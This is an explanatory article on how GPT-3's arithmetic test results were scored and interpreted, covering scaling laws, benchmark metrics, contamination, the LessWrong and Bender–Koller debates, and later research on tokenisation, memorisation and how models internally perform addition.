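# Overstated capability claims: GPT-3's mathematics and the dispute over emergent abilities

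## How language models are prompted, enlarged and scored

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by estimating what is likely to come next. Its developers train it for that one task on enormous collections of writing. Such programs can often do things that nobody specifically trained them to do, like translating a sentence or adding two numbers. Researchers use tests to find out which things a model can do, and they and others base claims about its abilities on the results.

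One long dispute over such claims began with GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in 2020. It answered many short sums correctly without being trained specifically for arithmetic, and its results became early evidence that language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. Researchers later asked whether the correct answers meant that the model could add, and whether the sudden improvements came from the models or from how they were scored.

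Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3 and seven smaller versions in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the smallest version has 125 million. The team trained all eight models on the same amount of text, so they are convenient for studying the effect of size.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before a model can process text, a separate program cuts it into tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models on a collection of web pages whose 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. Their vocabulary had 50,257 different tokens.

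The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again on the result.

The parameters determine these probabilities. They start as random numbers, and training adjusts them in small steps to make the token that actually came next in the training text more probable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer on emergent capabilities that programmers specify only the method of learning. They do not enter rules of grammar or a table of sums. Each training run has a random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in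 their seeds end with different parameters and may get different test scores.

This first, general round of training is called pre-training, and the pre-training loss measures how well it has gone. The loss for a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty in the right token gives zero, so a lower loss is better. Researchers average the loss over many tokens, usually from text held back from training. Because the average covers every kind of writing in the collection, and arithmetic makes up very little of it, a model could improve a good deal at addition while its loss hardly changed.

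Training compute, one measure of scale, is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it at about six operations per parameter per training token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the model's prediction, and roughly four more are used to work out how each parameter should change. GPT-3 and its smaller versions each trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues put the compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2.25 × 10²⁰ for the smallest version, a ratio of about 1,400 to one.

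### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and plotted their losses. The loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute, so long as neither of the other two was in short supply. It followed a power law, which means that multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95, and at that rate a tenfold increase reduces it by about 16 per cent.

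*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C stands for model size, data or compute, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the measurements. L∞ is a floor that no increase in C can break through. Kaplan and colleagues fitted their curves without a floor, though they noted that the improvement must flatten out at some point before the loss reaches zero. In language models α is small, so very large multiples of compute buy modest reductions in loss. With the value that Kaplan and colleagues found for well-allocated compute, 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent.

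Parameters and data also have to grow together. A model with too few parameters cannot represent everything in its training text, while much of a model's capacity stays undertrained if it has too many parameters for the amount of data. Later work has replaced the exact trend of 2020, as CSET notes, but improvement has generally remained smooth and predictable.

These laws describe the loss, but they do not give the score that a model of a certain size will reach on a particular task such as addition. OpenAI's researchers trained eight sizes of GPT-3 partly to see whether smooth scaling also held for language tasks.

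### Prompting with examples

Before GPT-3, the usual way to make a language model perform a task was fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on thousands of solved examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

Brown and colleagues phrased addition problems in the form "Q: What is 98 plus 45? A:", where the correct continuation is 143. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a handful or a few dozen solved sums in this form, followed by a new sum that breaks off after "A:". The solved sums make the model likely to continue with a bare number rather than another question or a remark about arithmetic. For most tasks they used between 10 and 100 examples, about as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. One-shot prompting uses a single example, while zero-shot prompting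 uses none and relies on an instruction or the question itself.

The model's parameters stay fixed throughout, so the examples affect its output only as part of the input. Brown and colleagues called this use of examples in-context learning, but in a footnote they left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it saw during training. The difference is considerable for addition, where a model might infer a rule from the solved sums, or the sums might only bring out something it had already learned in training.

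A score therefore measures how a model performs under a particular prompt. Elicitation is the use of prompting, fine-tuning or tools to bring out what a model can do, and better elicitation can raise a score a great deal. CSET gives the example of asking a model to think step by step, which can make it much better at mathematical tasks without further training. Researchers sometimes find such techniques long after a model is finished, so a failure under one prompt is weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

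### Scoring the answers

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring. The most common rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 if it is not. The average over all questions is the accuracy. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3 per cent used exact match, alone or with other measures. Exact match is easy to compute and leaves little room for argument in arithmetic, where an answer of 142 to the sum above is wrong.

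If the right answer is 143, exact match treats 142 and 975 as equally wrong. Token edit distance distinguishes them by counting the single-token additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. If each digit is a token, 142 is one change away from 143 and 975 is three changes away. The measure gives partial credit for matching digits, not for numerical closeness, so 142 and 943 get the same score.

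In a multiple-choice test, the tester can read off the probability that the model gives to each option as a continuation of the question, so the model need not write anything. The tester discards every other continuation, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Accuracy is 1 if that option is correct and 0 otherwise. With four options, blind guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right.

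Other scores use the model's probabilities directly. The simplest is the probability assigned to the correct option. The Brier score also includes the probabilities of the wrong options. It squares the difference between each option's probability and its true value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and adds up the squares. The score ranges from 0, when the model assigns all the probability to the correct option, to 2, when it assigns all of it to a single wrong option.

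Accuracy and the Brier score can rank the same two models in opposite order. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct option and 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 to the three others. Its accuracy on this question is 1, and its Brier score is 0.66. A second model assigns 0.49 to the correct option and 0.51 to a single wrong one. Its accuracy is 0, but its Brier score is 0.52, which is better.

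A correct answer earns the same score whether or not the model saw it during training. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, is hard to avoid when the data come from the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove overlaps by searching for thirteen-word sequences that appeared in both their tests and the training text. A bug in the filter let some overlaps through, and retraining the model would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect afterwards.

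### Four claims that a test result may have to carry

People who report on a model's performance may be making any of four claims, and they often run them together:

1. The model scored X on a test.
2. It carries out the procedure that the test's designers meant to measure.
3. It has a broader ability, such as mathematics.
4. The ability appeared suddenly as models grew, and nobody could have foreseen it.

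Someone overstates a capability when the evidence supports an earlier item on this list and the claim asserts a later one.

If a model gets 90 of 100 two-digit sums right, a claim about the score alone requires little more than a description of the questions, prompt and grading, and an allowance for chance, since another hundred sums might easily give 87 or 93. Even that allowance is often missing. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

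These answers don't show whether the model adds. Addition as schools teach it goes column by column, carries where necessary, and works for numbers of any length. But there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could give the same 90 answers by remembering sums or by using a shortcut that fails on longer numbers. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that educational testers have to rule out competing explanations of a result before they attribute it to the quality they set out to measure. People who test language models often skip that step. According to *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), many benchmarks do not clearly establish that success requires the capability in their name.

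Moving from sums to mathematics also raises a problem of coverage. Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a chain: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports the claim. It can fail for mundane reasons. Bean and colleagues point out that an exam without calculators, such as the American competition AIME, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on it would not predict performance with larger numbers.

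Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often present benchmark results as if they were the same thing as general capabilities. This is understandable, because people care less about the benchmark than about whether the system can do mathematics well enough for practical tasks. The benchmark itself may still be sound. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts the psychologist Samuel Messick's principle that the inference someone draws from a score needs validating more than the test itself. For example, the same set of sums may be good evidence about short addition but poor evidence about algebra.

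The last claim on the list is about a series of models, so a single score cannot support it. It is associated with the term "emergent ability", which a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues applied to abilities absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET separates two elements of the idea, suddenness and unpredictability, which need different evidence. A sudden change can still be predictable, as an eclipse is. Researchers can show that a change was sudden with scores from models spaced closely enough in size to locate it. To show that it was also unpredictable, they need more, such as serious but unsuccessful attempts to forecast it from the smaller models.

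The four claims are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. A score can jump from one model size to the next even when nobody knows how the larger model gets its answers. This shows a jump in the score, but calling it a jump in mathematical ability requires the same further evidence as any other claim about mathematics. An overstated claim goes beyond its evidence but may still be true, and later tests may support or refute it.

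## What GPT-3's arithmetic test showed and what was claimed from it

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems to see how it would handle questions that were probably not in its training data. They grouped the problems with other unusual tasks, such as unscrambling words, and described them as a test of simple "on-the-fly" reasoning. Any arithmetic ability GPT-3 had came from learning to predict ordinary text and from the solved problems in its prompt.

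### The ten tasks and the scores

Eight of the ten tasks were addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two, three, four and five digits. The ninth was multiplication of numbers with up to two digits. The tenth, which Brown and colleagues called one-digit composite, combined three one-digit numbers with two operations, as in 6+(4\*8). For each task they generated 2,000 random problems, gave the same set to all eight models and scored the answers by exact match. Each few-shot prompt contained 50 solved problems.

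The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the tasks.

| Task | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, one example | GPT-3, 50 examples | 13-billion-parameter model, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100 | 55.5 |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.2 | 8.4 |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 | under 10 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 | 7.05 |
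| One-digit composite | 9.75 | 14.3 | 21.3 | under 10 |

With 50 examples, GPT-3 was at least as accurate at subtraction as at addition, except on two-digit problems, where it was slightly less accurate. It got 98.9 per cent of two-digit and 94.2 per cent of three-digit subtractions right. It scored 25 to 26 per cent on four-digit addition and subtraction, and 9 to 10 per cent on five-digit problems.

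These scores are statistically reliable. With 2,000 problems, chance in the selection of problems moves a result of 80.2 per cent by less than two points either way. A perfect score on two-digit addition means that GPT-3, given the same kind of prompt, would very probably miss fewer than one such problem in 400.

The low scores are harder to interpret because Brown and colleagues gave no baseline for them. A program that answered 0 to every composite problem would get about 9 per cent right, since the problems often involve multiplying by zero or subtracting equal numbers. GPT-3 scored 9.75 per cent without examples and 21.3 per cent with 50 examples. Brown and colleagues took the higher score as a sign of "some robustness beyond just single operations", but GPT-3 still failed nearly four out of five of these problems, which contained only single-digit numbers.

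On two-digit addition with 50 examples, the six smallest models scored between 2.0 and 11.9 per cent, and on three-digit addition none of them reached 1 per cent. Brown and colleagues pointed out the "significant jump" from the 13-billion-parameter model to the full GPT-3. But the full model is more than thirteen times as large, and they trained no models of intermediate size, so their results cannot show how abrupt the improvement was. Later researchers rescored GPT-3's answers with partial credit, which changed the shape of the curve relating score to model size.

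The size of the jump also depends on how many examples the prompt contains. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0 per cent of two-digit additions right with one example but 55.5 per cent with 50, and the two next smaller models also did worse with 50. With one example, accuracy therefore jumps from 73.0 to 99.6 per cent between the 13-billion-parameter model and the largest model, and with 50 it jumps from 55.5 to 100 per cent.

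### Shorter numbers in the longer tests

Brown and colleagues picked the numbers for the test they called three-digit addition at random from 0 to 999. Only 900 of those 1,000 numbers have three digits, so both numbers have three digits in 81 per cent of the problems (0.9 × 0.9). The proportion is the same for the two-, four- and five-digit tests, because a tenth of the numbers in each range have fewer digits. The appendix's example of four-digit addition, 9923 plus 617, includes a three-digit number.

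This makes little difference to the main result. Even if GPT-3 solved every three-digit problem that contained a shorter number, it would still have had to solve about 76 per cent of the full-length problems to score 80.2 per cent overall.

The uncertainty is much greater where the scores are low. GPT-3's 25.5 per cent on four-digit addition could mean anything from 8 to 31 per cent on pairs in which both numbers actually have four digits. For multiplication, the score on pairs in which both numbers actually have two digits could be as low as 13 per cent, with problems like 24 times 7 making up the rest of the correct answers.

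On the five-digit task, a model could score 9.5 per cent by solving half of the problems that include a shorter number and none of the problems with two five-digit numbers. GPT-3's results were probably not split so sharply, and nearly all of the problems with a shorter number also include a five-digit one. But Brown and colleagues inferred from the four- and five-digit scores that GPT-3 had "at least some capacity to generalize to larger numbers of digits", and they published one overall score per task. Scores broken down by the length of both numbers would have supported the inference better.

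### The search for memorised problems

The two-digit addition test has only 10,000 possible problems, few enough to memorise, while the three-digit test has a million. In what they called a spot-check, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for each three-digit addition problem in the test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions, and a corresponding search found 2 of 2,000 subtractions. They concluded that GPT-3 could have memorised only "a trivial fraction" of its correct answers.

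The search is good evidence against the explanation that GPT-3 had seen these questions in roughly this form and recited the answers. It answered about 1,600 of the three-digit additions correctly, and the 17 matches would account for about 1 per cent of those. If recitation explained the scores, GPT-3 should also have done better on addition, where the search found more matches, but it scored 14 percentage points higher on subtraction.

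The search would have missed sums written in other ways, though. If the test problem was 556 + 497, it would have missed 497 + 556, "the sum of 556 and 497", the same numbers in a column, and two figures and a total in a company's accounts. These forms would have to be very common in the training data to explain 1,600 correct answers, which seems unlikely for three-digit numbers but less so for small ones. Brown and colleagues reported no such search for two-digit addition, where a complete table of sums would be smallest and where GPT-3 had its perfect score.

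Searching the training data for whole problems also cannot show whether a model has memorized parts of them. A model that had learned that 56 plus 97 is 153 could use this in hundreds of three-digit sums it had never seen. Later researchers found that arithmetic accuracy is affected by how often particular numbers occur in the training text and how the model's tokens divide them.

### The missed carries

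Brown and colleagues based a second argument against memorisation on their inspection of GPT-3's wrong answers. They often found mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which they took to suggest that the model was "actually attempting to perform the relevant computation".

To add 556 and 497 by the school method, one adds 6 and 7, writes 3 and carries 1. The middle column then makes 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and the last column makes 10, for a total of 1,053. Forgetting the first carry gives 1,043, and forgetting the second gives 953. People who know the method make these mistakes when they slip. If a model looked up answers in a table and found no entry, there would be no particular reason for its answer to be wrong by exactly 1 in a single column.

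That is a reasonable argument against the model looking up answers in a memorized table, but it is weaker against other shortcuts. The answer 1,043 is also the correct answer to 556 plus 487. A model that matched a new problem to a similar one it remembered could therefore give the same wrong answer without trying to carry at all. Brown and colleagues did not say how many of the roughly 400 wrong answers to three-digit additions had this form, so nobody can compare the pattern with what a cruder method would produce.

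GPT-3 must usually have handled carries somehow, because it got 80.2 per cent of the three-digit additions right, while a program that added each column correctly but never carried would get only 30 per cent. The same program would get 55 per cent of the two-digit additions right, almost exactly what the 13-billion-parameter model scored with 50 examples. This match is surely a coincidence, since the model got only 8.4 per cent on three digits, where the program would get 30, but it shows the risk of inferring a model's procedure from one score.

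### From "reasonable proficiency" to "proto-AGI"

Summarizing these results, Brown and colleagues credited GPT-3 with "reasonable proficiency at moderately complex arithmetic". This is a fair and even modest description of how it added and subtracted short numbers when the prompt included examples. But they also applied the description to prompts without examples, where it is generous. Without examples, GPT-3 got about a third of the three-digit additions right, and its score on the composite problems was close to that of a program that always answers 0.

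Academic summaries could stay close to this and still omit a qualification. In *A Survey on GPT-3*, Zong and Krishnamachari (2022) credited the model with "distinctive strength" in arithmetic on numbers of up to three digits, but did not mention that this strength was limited to certain operations. GPT-3 got about 70 per cent of the two-digit multiplications wrong, even with 50 examples.

Some readers went much further. On LessWrong, a forum where AI is often discussed, a user called dmtea counted the arithmetic scores among the most revolutionary results of the decade. Dmtea thought they showed "an agent that can reason like us" and that progress to complex algebra seemed inevitable with more parameters alone. Dmtea also called GPT-3 the "first ever proto-AGI", meaning an early form of artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-like abilities, and predicted that a model ten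 to a hundred times larger would almost certainly use calculus and trigonometry in a human-like way, given a few examples.

dmtea did give an argument for this. GPT-3 did much better with examples than without, and its parameters did not change in between. So the improvement must have happened while the model was reading the prompt, which meant that it could detect and continue arbitrary patterns, and this amounted to general reasoning. The first part is right. The last step does not follow, because the scores would also rise if GPT-3 already knew how to add and the examples only made clear that a sum was wanted.

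Dmtea also suggested training an untrained model of GPT-3's size briefly on a few hundred sums to see whether it could learn to calculate without first learning language. Dmtea wrote that success would be evidence for general reasoning, but failure would not be evidence against it, because the reasoning might come from learning language. Language models did later learn calculus, but their developers had changed much more than the number of parameters, and the 2020 arithmetic results were weak evidence for the forecast.

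### "A disappointing paper" and the replies

The LessWrong discussion had started with a hostile review, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (nostalgebraist, 2020), written immediately after GPT-3's release. The pseudonymous blogger had worked a good deal with the previous model, GPT-2, and was enthusiastic about such models in general, but complained that Brown and colleagues had mostly pursued benchmark scores and had not thought through what tests like the arithmetic one were supposed to show.

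For the sake of argument, nostalgebraist granted that GPT-3 was not using a stored table and considered two other explanations. GPT-3 might have learned real arithmetic from the many numbers in its training text. The examples in the prompt should then hardly matter, which would make arithmetic a poor demonstration of few-shot learning. Or GPT-3 might be able to learn any formal system from examples, including invented ones in which the plus sign means something else. The examples would then matter a great deal, but this ability would be so remarkable in a language model that Brown and colleagues would surely have presented it as their main result.

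An intermediate possibility, which nostalgebraist thought Brown and colleagues probably had in mind, is that GPT-3 learned to add during training and uses the examples to recognise that it should add now. The objection to this was that nobody who can add needs 50 examples to recognise the task, since it is unclear what the fiftieth could rule out that the first 49 had not.

The scores partly bear this out. On two-digit addition, a single example raised GPT-3's score from 76.9 to 99.6 per cent, so the other 49 could add at most 0.4 points. On three-digit addition, the first example accounted for 31 of the 46 points gained. These gains look like recognition of a task. On four-digit addition, however, the first example added 10 points and the other 49 added 11.5, so the later examples also helped, though it is unclear how. Brown and colleagues wrote only that adaptation to the task, "or at the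 very least recognition of the task", was important.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gave better evidence of learning from the prompt in its word puzzles than in its arithmetic test, because such puzzles, unlike sums, are rare in ordinary text. In one puzzle, GPT-3 had to recover a word with random symbols or spaces between its letters. It got 8.3 per cent right without examples, 45.4 per cent with one and 67.2 per cent with a hundred.

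Many readers disliked the review. One reply held that general reasoning was the simplest explanation, because it would account for the sums, the word analogies and the use of newly invented words. Another argued that GPT-3's type of network is not naturally suited to arithmetic, so the fact that it had learned any was evidence that it could generalise. Summers-Stay asked how few-shot learning works. The tokens of a scrambled word carry no information about its letters, and it seemed unlikely that the model had seen enough scrambled words on the web to learn all the combinations. The comment ended by asking what happens inside the model when it solves a maths problem, which the scores could not show.

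The discussion produced a test that could separate knowledge of addition from general reasoning. An experimenter would invent an operation, show the model examples such as 3@7=8, and compare its scores on that operation with its scores on real sums. If the model reasoned generally, the scores should be about the same, and success should depend on how complicated the invented rules were rather than on how closely they resembled ordinary arithmetic. Another participant pointed out that many people would fail such a test, so the model's failure would be hard to interpret.

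nostalgebraist also suspected that GPT-3 relied on subtle forms of memorisation that the search could not detect, but offered no evidence that it did. In a later review of the post, the blogger stood by most of the criticisms and withdrew a few statements. It had been wrong to call this about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable in 2020, since it is valuable to know what happens at a much larger scale. The blogger had also been too confident that enlarged models are fundamentally like smaller ones.

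### A prediction that arithmetic was out of reach

Some readers overstated GPT-3's arithmetic ability, but two critics of language models had already overstated the opposite case. In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. They held that a language model, which sees only text, might learn some reflection of meaning but not meaning itself.

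In an appendix to their paper, Bender and Koller apply this to arithmetic. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and printed the first five continuations. Four had a number after "equals" (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text.

This was about right as a description of the model they tested, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The GPT-3 model closest to it in size, with 760 million, got 0.7 per cent of two-digit additions right without examples and 3.5 per cent with 50. But five random continuations of one unfinished sentence are weak evidence of what the same model might do with a better prompt, and no evidence of what larger models can do. Within months of their test, Brown and colleagues reported that the largest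 GPT-3 model, also a pure language model in their sense, solved 76.9 per cent of two-digit additions without examples.

GPT-3's success at these sums does not necessarily refute Bender and Koller's broader thesis that text alone cannot convey meaning. They held that solving such sums requires a model to interpret language in terms of an outside world, here the world of numbers. Either GPT-3 did interpret the sums this way, or a model can solve them without doing so. Someone who holds the thesis can choose the second explanation, but then has to give up arithmetic as a test of it. Bender and Koller had allowed elsewhere in the paper that memorising many responses might bring high scores on a test that does not demand perfection.

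## Whether correct sums reflected a general method of addition

GPT-3 could have recalled its correct answers, pieced them together from familiar parts, or used a procedure that works for any two numbers. Each method would produce different mistakes. A model that recalls answers should do well on sums that are common in its training text and badly on rare ones. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well whatever the numbers, and if it can add four-digit numbers, it should also be able to add eight-digit numbers, perhaps with a few more errors.

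### Recall and the frequency of numbers

One early argument that GPT-3 recalled sums rather than calculated them rests on two prompts. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning*, typed sums into a demonstration page on OpenAI's website. GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 to 12345678 + 87654321. When they shortened the second number to 8765432, it gave the same answer instead of 21111110. They guessed that GPT-3 could not calculate and had remembered the first sum, which may well appear on many web pages.

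The example suggests that a familiar-looking prompt can trigger a stored answer. It is weak evidence about short sums, because GPT-3 already failed most five-digit problems. The guess that GPT-3 recalled stored answers also fits badly with another observation by Wang and colleagues, that GPT-3 handled numbers up to 1,000 perfectly, since Brown and colleagues had found very few such sums in the training data.

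The main experiment in the same paper used BART, a smaller language model that the team could train further. They trained it on sums in which both numbers and the answer had three digits, until it solved every test sum of that kind. On three-digit numbers with a four-digit total, such as 500 + 600, it then got none of 1,500 right. When at least one of the numbers had two digits and the total had three, it got 15 of 1,500 right. Since BART solved new three-digit sums, it had evidently learned something other than a table of answers, but it had not learned column addition. It may simply have learned that every number has three digits, which was true of everything in its training set.

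In a larger study of recall, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) looked at individual numbers instead of whole sums. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so they used three similar models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte collection. The largest was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each number occurred in the Pile and then gave the models problems like "What is 24 times 18?", with a first number below 100 and a second from 1 to 50. They measured the performance gap, which is the accuracy on the most frequent tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

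With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 88.2 per cent of the additions right, but its accuracy was 16.8 percentage points higher on problems with numbers common in the training data than on those with rare ones. In multiplication it got 35.9 per cent right, and the gap was 77.6 points. The gaps grew to 21.9 points for addition and 89.9 for multiplication when Razeghi and colleagues ranked problems by how often the first number and the correct answer occurred within five words of each other. They argued that a model that had learned arithmetic would show no such gaps, and that Brown and colleagues' search of the training data for whole sums therefore could not rule out reliance on that data.

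These results are much stronger for multiplication than for addition. If GPT-J did at least as well on the most common numbers as it did on average, it got between 71 and 83 per cent of additions with the rarest numbers right. It is unlikely to have reached such scores by recalling rare sums, although even the "rare" numbers occurred millions of times in the Pile. Round numbers like 10, 20 and 50 are also both common in text and easy to add or multiply. Each tenth contained only about ten numbers, so a few round ones could account for much of a gap in accuracy. Razeghi and colleagues made no causal claim and acknowledged that they might have missed such confounders. A model with a general but imprecise procedure might also be more precise with numbers that appeared more often in its training data.

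They also ran a test close to the one that came out of the LessWrong discussion of GPT-3, replacing the word "plus" with the symbol # so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. With 16 examples it got 26.2 per cent right, compared with 88.6 per cent when the prompt used "plus". So GPT-J could add, but it was poor at inferring from examples that it should. This suggests that the examples in an ordinary addition prompt mostly bring out a skill the model already has. GPT-3 was about thirty times larger and may have inferred the operation more easily.

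### Tokens and the order of digits

Models have difficulty with sums partly because a tokeniser splits numbers into pieces based on which strings are common in text, and these pieces may not match the columns of a sum. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, give the example of 132, which might become "1" and "32", while 232 becomes "23" and "2". To add these numbers by columns, a model has to know that the final 2 of 132 is inside the token "32", while the final 2 of 232 is a separate token.

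Researchers trained T5, a Google language model, on 1,000 additions, writing the numbers in different ways. With ordinary numerals, a version with 220 million parameters barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got no sums right at five digits or more. With a space between the digits, so that each was a separate token, its accuracy was much higher but fell to zero at 15 digits. It was nearly perfect up to 15 digits when a label after each digit gave its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0".

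More training data removed most of these differences. After training on 10 million examples of sums with up to 30 digits, the model exceeded 99.9 per cent accuracy with almost every format and reached 97.9 per cent with ordinary numerals. A model can therefore still learn addition from an awkward format, but with more difficulty. A low score may reflect the tokeniser and a shortage of examples rather than a limit of the model.

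Addition is also harder for a language model because it normally writes the leading digit first, whereas people adding on paper start with the units. The leading digit can depend on every other digit in the problem. For example, 45455 + 54544 is 99999, but 45455 + 54545 is 100000. If a model writes the answer backwards, it needs only two digits and a possible carry at each step.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model of 10.6 million parameters, trained from scratch on sums with up to three digits. (A transformer is the type of network that GPT-3 and most other language models use.) With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85 per cent, even with 10,000 training examples. With the digits of the answers reversed, the model learned to add perfectly from about 2,500 examples. It needed about 2,000 if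 each example also listed the column totals and carries, and 1,000 if each spelled out every step, though these last examples were about twenty times as long as plain ones.

Nogueira and colleagues had seen no such benefit from reversal. Their models learned sums of up to 60 digits almost perfectly in either order, and most were less accurate on unfamiliar lengths when the digits were reversed. The two findings are compatible, because Nogueira and colleagues used models pretrained on a great deal of text, labelled the place value of every digit and trained on far more examples, which left the usual order at little disadvantage.

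Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3 on 1,000 additions and tested them without examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training examples | Davinci | Curie | Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Usual digit order | 34 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Reversed answers | 80.9 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| Column totals and carries | 88.7 | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| Every step spelled out | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

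Davinci, the most capable of the three, could thus carry out the school method almost without error once it had learned to write down the steps. Even Ada could, though it had solved almost no sums in the usual format. These scores show what GPT-3 could learn, but not which method it used in 2020, when it wrote only the answer. They are also hard to compare with Brown and colleagues' scores, because Lee and colleagues put spaces between the digits in the plain and reversed formats, which is unusual in ordinary text. In subtraction, the reversed format lowered Davinci's score from 84.8 to 66.0 per cent. Lee and colleagues suspected that the model first had to unlearn its habit of writing numbers forwards.

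Their small model provides good evidence against pure recall. They removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers from its training examples, and when it wrote the digits of its answers in reverse order, it still solved sums containing those numbers. It could also partly transfer what it had learned about a digit from one column to another. When no number in its training examples ended in 5, it still correctly answered 66 per cent of the sums with numbers ending in 5.

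But the same model failed when the length of the numbers changed. After training on one-digit and three-digit numbers, it could not add two-digit numbers, and after training on numbers of up to seven digits, it could not add eight-digit numbers. Spelling out the steps did not help. A model that had learned the steps on sums of up to three digits was given 8465 and 3541 to add. It copied them as 846 and 351, then added those correctly. Lee and colleagues concluded that their models had learned more than a list of answers, but not a flexible algorithm.

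Nogueira and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that models cannot learn rules of addition that work for numbers of any length, regardless of model size or the number of training examples. Yet their largest model, a T5 with 3 billion parameters, got 98.8 per cent of 60-digit additions right after training on numbers of up to 50 digits. When trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, it and the smaller models scored zero on 20-digit additions. Going from 50 to 60 digits may have been an easy step, but the 98.8 per cent score is difficult to reconcile with the claim that models cannot learn such rules at all.

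### What happens inside a model that adds

In these experiments, researchers infer a model's method from its answers. With access to a model's parameters, they can also examine the numbers it computes before it answers a sum. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private, so this second kind of research uses other models.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, the model that Razeghi and colleagues had tested, got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0 per cent.

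A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that in these lists, the representation of a number a is approximately a combination of a straight line, which grows with a, and four circles. On each circle, a number's position is given by

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

where T is 2, 5, 10 or 100. The circle with T = 10 records the last digit, so 3, 13 and 23 share a position on it. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. A line combined with a circle traces a spiral, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

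Addition then resembles moving the hand of a clock. On a face with ten hours, starting at 7 and moving forward 8 hours lands on 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with T = 100 gives the last two digits in the same way, and the line distinguishes 15 from 115. In GPT-J, parts of the network called attention heads first bring the representations of both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

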